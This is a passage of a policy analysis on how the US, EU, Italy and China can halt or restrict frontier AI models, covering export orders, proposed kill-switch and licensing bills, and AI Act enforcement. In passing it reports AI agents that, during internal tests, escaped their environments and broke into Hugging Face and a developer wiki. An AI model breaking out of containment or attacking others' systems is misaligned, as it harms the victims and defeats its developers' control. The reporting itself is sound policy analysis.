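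Such an assessment would be most useful if CAISI had run the same tests on Fable 5 and its competitors. In a letter on 18 June, four House members, two from each party, had asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had evaluated them all by one standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

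### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce's case depends on what it treats as the export: the model's weights, its answers or the use of the running model. A chip sold to a foreign buyer crosses a border, but Fable 5 stays on the developer's servers while customers send it questions and receive answers over the internet.

Export law applies most clearly to the weights, since anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An engineer from India who works with the weights in San Francisco could therefore need a licence. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so this argument applies only to some of its employees. Rozenshtein warns that excluding those employees could remove some of the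 people needed to fix the security problem. Two weeks later Commerce exempted them for Mythos 5, giving up much of the part of the order that had the clearest legal basis.

A model's answers could also count as exports. The regulations define controlled "technology" as information needed to develop or use other controlled items, which include some hacking tools. If a user abroad got instructions for building such a tool from Fable 5, Anthropic would have exported that information, even if the model's weights never left the United States. Rozenshtein considers this argument plausible. But it covers only the dangerous answers, and would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block those answers, which was the fact in dispute. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Commerce's letter did not mention answers or say which controlled items they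 might help someone build.

This leaves remote access, which matters most because nearly all of Anthropic's customers use it. Commerce's legal case here is weak. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, it said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the provider does not transfer the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce does not already have that power.

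Commerce could answer that access to a model can reveal more than access to ordinary software. In distillation, a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. Export rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model a controlled release. The comparison is reasonable but not decisive, since distillation may be a much more practical way to copy what makes the product valuable.

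Both legal provisions that Commerce cited are open to challenge. One allows licence requirements when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order covered foreigners from every country. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technologies, and the four House members asked whether Commerce had skipped the consultation and public notice it requires. Kessler told the House committee that is-informed letters don't necessarily get the same review by other departments as licences. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Anthropic's models became available again eight days later, which probably made a ruling on these questions less likely.

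Commerce had other options, though none was clearly better for an emergency. The Treasury has used the law behind trade sanctions to cut Russia off from some cloud services, but Congress exempted "informational materials" from that law, which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests Commerce could publish a control on models with certain technical features. Every developer would then know in advance what might lead to an order.

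### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

The executive order of 2 June directed federal agencies to set up a "voluntary framework" for frontier models. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

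OpenAI released the next major model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing because the administration now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. Lawfare reached a similar conclusion in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Kessler came close to agreeing when a congressman asked him how the government could make the next developer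 cooperate. He said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

OpenAI could formally have refused the delay. A licensing law would have made an unapproved release illegal, but without one, Commerce would first have had to send OpenAI a letter like the one Anthropic received. That difference probably mattered little, because OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose two models two weeks earlier. The arrangement resembles the Emirati central bank's nominally voluntary guidance to banks. Nobody outside OpenAI and the government can say whether OpenAI would have agreed to the delay without Anthropic's example.

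This informal system has advantages for enforcement. The government can act on a new danger within days, and it delayed GPT-5.6's broad release by only about twelve days. The system also seems to have changed the behaviour of a company that had not received an order, which no fine under SB 53 has done so far.

The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but refused to publish it. Developers therefore can't tell beforehand what their models must do to pass, and they have no obvious way to appeal. The secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether officials treat competitors alike.

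The government's approval of GPT-5.6 also did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which began the weekend after the government cleared the model for broad release. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models responsible. OpenAI was using it in an internal test, which conditions on a public launch would not have covered.

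### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Anthropic was already fighting a different government sanction. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive contracts and keep its products out of what other contractors deliver. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions.

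The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

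The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Nearly every developer can change the models it runs for customers, so the government could make much the same argument against any of them.

A government can make companies follow safety rules by excluding them from contracts, but here the government used exclusion against a company that wanted to keep its own limits. The threat is greatest for companies that depend on government customers. Anthropic had enough other business to list its shares in November while the ruling stood, but a small defence contractor might have given in.

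The designation also made the June order look suspicious. The government reportedly had no plans to impose export controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

The evidence that the June order was political is mixed. Amazon had a financial stake in Anthropic's success, so if it did raise the alarm, it probably wasn't part of a campaign against the company. The government also lifted the order within three weeks, and it delayed OpenAI's model too. But OpenAI received only a request and could still hold a limited launch, whereas the order to Anthropic led to a worldwide shutdown on a Friday evening. Anthropic had reportedly turned down an earlier request, which could explain the difference, but outsiders can't check this without the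 government's records.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its main concern is how a president could use the power, for example to give the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or to hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but a company that fears such treatment has reason to avoid criticising the government, even if nobody threatens it.

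### Bills that would authorise stop orders

Several critics of the June order wanted the government to keep the power to issue such orders, but with conditions. Three of the four House members who questioned Commerce on 18 June sponsored bills five weeks later that would authorise similar orders. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin joined the Democrat Lori Trahan on the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as pending in committee.

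Two stronger proposals followed. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have an older bill from September 2025. A year later they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

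| Bill | What would trigger a stop | Who would decide | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (July text) | An imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Development, internal use or release |
| AI Kill Switch | A system that can cause catastrophic harm | Homeland Security Secretary | Operation of the system, in whole or part |
| SAFE AI | Unacceptable danger, or a serious and immediate one | Commerce Secretary | Release, with tests before internal use too |
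| MONITOR | Lack of approval | New regulator in Commerce | Release |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Failure to take part in federal testing | Nobody; the ban is automatic | Release |

The July text of FRONTIER would have imposed conditions that were absent from Commerce's action in June. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, but it would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding. Each order would have to include the reasons for it and the conditions for lifting it. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent.

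A developer could demand a fast administrative hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal district court in Washington. This review is valuable because mistakes would be expensive. OpenAI's revenue is roughly $137 million a day, so if a wrongly suspended model earned half of that, a 45-day order would cost the company about $3 billion in sales.

Fable 5 probably would not have met FRONTIER's test. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For a cyber weapon, the model must also provide help that is not otherwise publicly available. If, as Anthropic says, GPT-5.5 could provide the same help, the order would have failed. By Sacks's account, the order might have been lawful, but only if Commerce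 showed that damage on that scale was imminent.

FRONTIER would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could still argue that it may repeat the June order, because the reason it cited then, the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models, is different from such a risk.

An earlier version of the Obernolte-Trahan bill left the decision to a judge. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, independent verification organisations would monitor the most powerful models. If one of these organisations found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. A court order is less open to political abuse than an order by a cabinet member, but the court may need weeks to hear the evidence.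 The July text keeps the private verification organisations and requires them to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

Trahan has since revised FRONTIER, without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the new version as less prescriptive than the other two main proposals, MONITOR and SAFE AI. It contains no binding federal safety standards but lets the government block dangerous models. The July text would have displaced state laws such as SB 53. A draft that senators were negotiating in September would have done the same, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws.

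MONITOR would turn the administration's informal practice into a licensing law, with independent verification organisations doing the checking. The government would not have to prove an emergency, and a slow regulator could delay a harmless model without formally refusing it.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. This makes it better suited to a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where the harm came from an internal test. The Act could also limit how fast a developer's models improve. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises due process, and in it Jacobs promises civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority". The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately,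 but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this the bill's biggest problem.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down, whereas the other bills largely assume that a company can carry out a stop order. Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence, could then choose a response to match the danger, from a slowdown to a full shutdown. This would let officials act early on weak evidence without taking a whole product offline. Lieu says that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June because it lacked a clear legal power.

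Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025) would ban the release of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless the developer takes part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. On request, the developer would have to hand over code, training data and model weights. The department would then send the developer a report on the risks, but a developer that cooperated fully could release the model even if it had done very badly in the tests. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill has no special provision for court review, so a developer would have to rely on general administrative law.

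The fines in these bills are much larger than SB 53's. Under FRONTIER's July text, defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, about 7 percent of OpenAI's daily revenue, and wilful defiance would be a crime. The Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $20 million a day, or about 15 percent. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would set a minimum of $1 million a day, just under 1 percent, and no maximum. If a forbidden model earned half of OpenAI's revenue, the company could pay $20 million a day and still keep almost $50 million of that income, before costs. The fine alone might not make a company obey, but a judge could also order it to comply and punish it for contempt.

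Daily fines would better enforce ordinary safety rules. Under FRONTIER's July text, a large developer that did not follow its own safety framework would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. If the developer ran a required test 90 days late, the maximum fine could reach $90 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

None of these bills is law, and those formally introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors would have to introduce them again in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

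### Anthropic's own proposal

Anthropic wants the government to have a power like the one Commerce used against it, but with safeguards. A few days before the June letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block models that outside assessments show to be unacceptably risky. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". When Anthropic switched off its models, it repeated that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

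In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. It would also let the government block risky training, going further than the power over releases Amodei had called for in June.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", the shaping of rules to suit the companies they are meant to control. Anthropic can easily afford testing and resident evaluators, but a new competitor might not be able to. Established developers also have much of the technical expertise, so officials may adopt standards that those companies already meet.

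How far the criticism applies depends on which companies a law covers. FRONTIER's July text would require continuous outside assessment only for developers that have more than $5 billion in revenue and spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, so few start-ups would have to pay for it. MONITOR's approval requirement could be a greater obstacle for a newcomer, because a company with one product earns nothing while it waits, whereas Anthropic or OpenAI can keep selling older models.

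## The European Union's powers over general-purpose AI models

The European Union already has many of the powers that the bills in Congress would create. Under its AI Act, which became law in 2024, the European Commission can demand a developer's test records, examine its model, order the model off the market and fine the company. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, but by early December it had publicly used only the mildest, the power to demand information.

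### Models with systemic risk

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can try to show that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk. The rules apply regardless of revenue, so a start-up with one large model has the same duties as Google.

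The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. According to the Commission, the criteria include the model's measured capabilities, number of users and access to tools. This partly answers Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to compute thresholds, because the Commission could designate a small model that turned out to be unusually good at hacking.

Every provider (the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the market) has to keep technical documentation, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also:

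- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and attack

According to Fortune, the Commission's examples of systemic risk include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Models already on the market then generally have until August 2027 to comply, as Wilson Sonsini notes, but developers have since replaced most of them.

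### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The Act doesn't specify which tests a provider must run or how good its security must be. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of this detail, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A provider that signs the Code can show it complies with the Act by following the Code. For a model with systemic risk, that includes giving the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards around the time of release. The AI Office therefore sees more than the summary that California makes developers publish.

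Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

Meta still has to obey the Act and show in some other way that its measures are adequate. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) points out that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories more trust and tells other companies to expect more requests for information. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. That will probably help a signatory that made an honest effort, but may not help one that ignored a clear commitment.

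The Code is not law, so to fine a company the Commission has to show that it breached the Act, not merely the Code. But a company can't escape its duties by writing a vague safety framework, as it might under SB 53. The duty to reduce systemic risk comes from the Act, so the AI Office can conclude that a framework doesn't meet that duty even if the company followed the framework fully.

### From a request for information to a recall

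The Commission's formal powers are in four articles of the Act.

| Article | Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | To check whether a provider complies |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require compliance, new safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | When necessary and appropriate; new safeguards require an evaluation that raised serious concern |
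| 101 | Impose a fine | For an intentional or negligent breach, including a refusal to cooperate |

Suppose again that a developer has skipped its biological weapons test before a release. The AI Office would probably start by talking to the developer informally. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if these dialogues are not enough.

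The AI Office could then formally request the test results and set a deadline. The developer would have to admit that there were none, refuse to answer or make them up. Refusing and lying are offences in themselves, so the Commission could fine the developer for either without proving that the model was dangerous.

In the European Commission's official text, *Article 101* sets one maximum fine for every offence it lists, 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph mistakenly gives the maximum for ignoring a request as 1 percent of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million. Those figures probably come from Article 99, which covers misleading answers to national authorities and to the organisations that certify AI products.

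If a company does not answer a request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (August 2026).

If the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through the kind of interface customers use or by other means, including access to the source code. In the example, the Commission could run the missing biological test. California has no such power under SB 53.

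Before demanding access or ordering changes, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the developer. The developer might offer to run the test before every future release and to block certain biology questions until then. The Commission can make such commitments legally binding and close the case. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. A settlement is faster than a contested case, but the public may never learn whether the developer broke the law.

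If there is no settlement, Article 93 lets the Commission require new safeguards or, at the extreme, tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, withdrawal would mean cutting off European customers. A recall makes little sense for a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can retrieve copies already downloaded.

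Lawyers disagree about how strong this power is. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market, and that its powers ultimately amount to fines. Article 93 allows the Commission to require a restriction, so Scannell's first point seems wrong as stated. His second point is stronger, because Article 93 uses the word "request", and the penalty for refusing one is a fine under Article 101.

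That fine may be too small to force a determined company to comply. Suppose European customers bring in a fifth of OpenAI's revenue of about $50 billion a year, and all of it comes from a model that the Commission has ordered off the market. OpenAI could earn back the maximum fine of $1.5 billion in about eight weeks, before costs. A daily penalty would solve this problem. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it describes how to calculate the amount, but the paragraph that gives the Commission the power to impose penalties covers only fines. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission can charge up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply. Still, a company is unlikely to defy the Commission openly, since many European businesses would stop using a banned model.

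### The first four months

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins before it could compel either company to answer (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters, 31 July). The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. They were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

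MLex reports that more than 30 AI companies around the world received requests. Most may have had to answer only about copyright. Euractiv reports that the AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, focusing on those that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. It also asked some developers of the "most advanced" models about safety, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, would not name them or say how many there were.

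The safety questions covered how developers would prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission also wanted to know how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. In October she added that the security questions included whether developers run models in environments the models can't escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

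Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the August requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic had been in contact and had voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed on 14 October that the AI Office had found these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Both had signed the Code, but this did not protect them from formal requests after the break-ins.

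Between the two rounds of requests, the Commission raised the possibility of a recall. In early September it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German-language wiki for software developers in May. On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", but did not announce any step towards a recall. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely, but says this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned one in connection with specific incidents.

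By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. California had already sued OpenAI.

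### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

Both companies' models broke into other organisations' systems during internal tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Several lawyers therefore think the Commission has no case. Virkkunen said in October that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

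The Commission could argue that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent that attacks a real company has reached the real world. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. OpenAI meant to keep its agent inside a closed environment, so it could reply that the escape was an accident during laboratory testing. A court might dislike that answer, but it fits the definition better than the Commission's argument does.

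The Commission has also suggested that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market. The Act's preamble gives this some support. It exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its commercial products might not qualify for this exemption. The preamble also states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". But EU courts use a preamble to interpret a law's articles and don't let it override them.

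The Commission has an easier case when a model was already on sale. That may have been true of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI had released it in Europe by then, the exemption for tests before release would no longer have applied, and OpenAI would have had to assess and reduce the risks from the model's use, including OpenAI's own use of it. The Commission might have much more trouble with the other model, which was unreleased, although the two worked together in the same agent.

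Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to say how it interprets the exemption. The Commission told MLex that it would assess each incident individually, but Lagodinsky thinks this leaves companies without legal certainty. He says the Act needs updating if the exemption covers these incidents.

The location of the harm is a separate problem. The Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. But the duty to reduce systemic risk concerns risks "at Union level", and Hugging Face is an American company. The Commission has asked whether the break-ins affected any organisations based in the EU, according to Stanciuc, and European victims would help its case.

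The Commission may not need to show that there were European victims, because the offence would be failing to assess and control a risk, and an attack on an American company can show that the same model endangered European ones. This argument works only for a model that the developer sells in Europe. If a company kept its most dangerous model for internal use in California, the Commission would have a much weaker claim to regulate it, even if the model could do great damage in Europe.

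Timing could also help the two companies. The break-ins happened before the power to fine took effect on 2 August, and EU law generally forbids a heavier penalty than the one in force at the time of the offence. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that poor safeguards continued after that date, or that a company had given misleading answers to its questions.

### Fair procedure at a slow pace

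A developer has far better protection against the Commission than Anthropic had against the Commerce Department in June. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company preliminary findings and hear its reply. Companies also normally get at least ten working days to respond before the Commission issues an order against a model, unless the matter is urgent. They can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. An official who wanted to punish a political opponent would therefore have to defend the reasons before judges. The rules are also public, so developers can prepare for them.

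These protections take time. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and issued its first fine, €120 million, two years later. Court review can take much longer. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion under competition law in 2009 and finally lost the case in the EU's highest court in 2024.

A developer may sell a frontier model for only a few months before replacing it, so a withdrawal order at the end of a two-year investigation would take away almost none of what the developer gained from it. The Commission can act faster in an emergency, but it has never tried to under the AI Act. Binding commitments may therefore be more useful than withdrawal orders, because they can cover a developer's future models.

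Christoph sees an advantage in having one enforcer. National authorities enforce the EU's data protection law, and some have been slow or short of money. The AI Act makes the Commission the sole enforcer of its rules on general-purpose models, so a developer can't seek out the most lenient country. But if the Commission hesitates, no national authority can enforce those rules in its place.

The AI Office has few people for the job. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Christoph. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable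 models. Most of the copyright questions in the August requests instead went to more than 30 companies, although chasing missing documents is much easier than investigating a break-in.

Staff also need access to models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks, according to *La Comisión Europea exige a los proveedores de IA mayor control*, an AFP report in El Financiero. American and British organisations had gained access much earlier. Article 92 now lets the Commission demand access, but only to evaluate whether a provider complies or whether its model poses a systemic risk. It does not entitle European hospitals or banks to use a restricted model to find flaws in their own software.

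The Commission must also consider how the American government will react. Soares reports that when the Commission fined Google €890 million under the EU's digital competition law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". The State Department had already barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States in December 2025, weeks after the fine against X. Nearly all developers of the most capable models sold in Europe are American, so almost any large fine under the AI Act could bring a similar response.

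It is hard to tell how much this pressure restrains the Commission. It fined X and Google despite earlier American threats, and four months is not long for a European investigation. But a trade dispute would cost European exporters far more than the Commission could collect from an AI developer. Touzet thinks the first three to six months of enforcement will set the tone for years, so holding back now could have a lasting effect.

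### Italy's block of ChatGPT

National authorities can't enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but they can use other laws against the same companies, including data protection, consumer and criminal law. For example, on 30 March 2023, before the AI Act existed, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, told people too little about the collection and did not check users' ages. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy within about a day.

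The Garante then published a list of conditions for lifting the order. In response, OpenAI gave users more information, let people across Europe, not just in Italy, object to the use of their data for training, and added an age check for Italian users. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after four weeks.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks also rose. A national order can therefore take a model away from law-abiding users quickly, but it does little to stop someone determined to misuse it.

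The fine that followed was much less effective than the block. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times what the company had earned in Italy during the relevant period. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. By then, three years had passed since the block, which had achieved its main purpose long before.

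The Garante could act alone in 2023 because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU. OpenAI has since made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, so Ireland's regulator now takes the lead, and the other national authorities can act alone only in urgent cases, for up to three months. Any national authority can still act alone against a company with no establishment in the EU. In January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what it did with Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data at once, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores that week.

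## How China enforces its AI rules

DeepSeek told Italy's Garante that the law didn't apply to it, but it can't make that argument to a regulator in China. A Chinese developer needs official approval before it offers a chatbot to the public, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, can order a product offline without going to court. The CAC has used these powers mostly to control what chatbots say and where users' data goes. Chinese rules contain few binding duties on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons.

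### Assessment, filing and labels

China's main rules for chatbots, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, took effect in August 2023 (AGORA reproduces an English translation by China Law Translate). The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. The strictest duties apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means nearly every public chatbot.

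A company that wants to launch a chatbot starts with a security assessment. China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in 2024, and they became a national standard in November 2025. The company checks at least 4,000 items of its training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. It then asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a list of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a list of permitted ones. Without the second limit, a company could pass by making its model refuse anything remotely political.

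The company then files the service with the authorities. A generative AI product needs two filings, one for its algorithm with the central CAC and one for the service with the provincial office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. Officials test the model themselves and can reject it, so filing works much like licensing. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials had carried out one such review in a developer's conference room. The company failed the first time without a clear explanation and took months to pass.

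An app that only calls another company's approved model has an easier path, because it just registers with the local office. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 apps had registered locally, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 748 national filings at the end of 2025, so the CAC approved about 50 services a month in 2026, up from 37 a month the year before. Approval doesn't seem to be holding the industry back much, although the total leaves out companies that failed or gave up.

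Since September 2025, AI providers in China have had to label what their models generate. Text, images, sound and video need a label that people can notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata. App stores have to check how an AI app labels its output before they list it.

### Inspection and removal

Under the 2023 measures, officials can inspect a service after approving it and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter. Users are also easier to trace than in most countries. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, services that generate realistic media must verify each user's identity, for example through a phone or identity card number.

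Operating without a filing is the easiest breach to detect, because an app has to display its model's name and filing number, and a competitor, customer or app store can notice if either is missing. If the CAC or a local office finds a breach, it can order the company to correct it, tell app stores to remove the product, or suspend the service. It can also have foreign services blocked.

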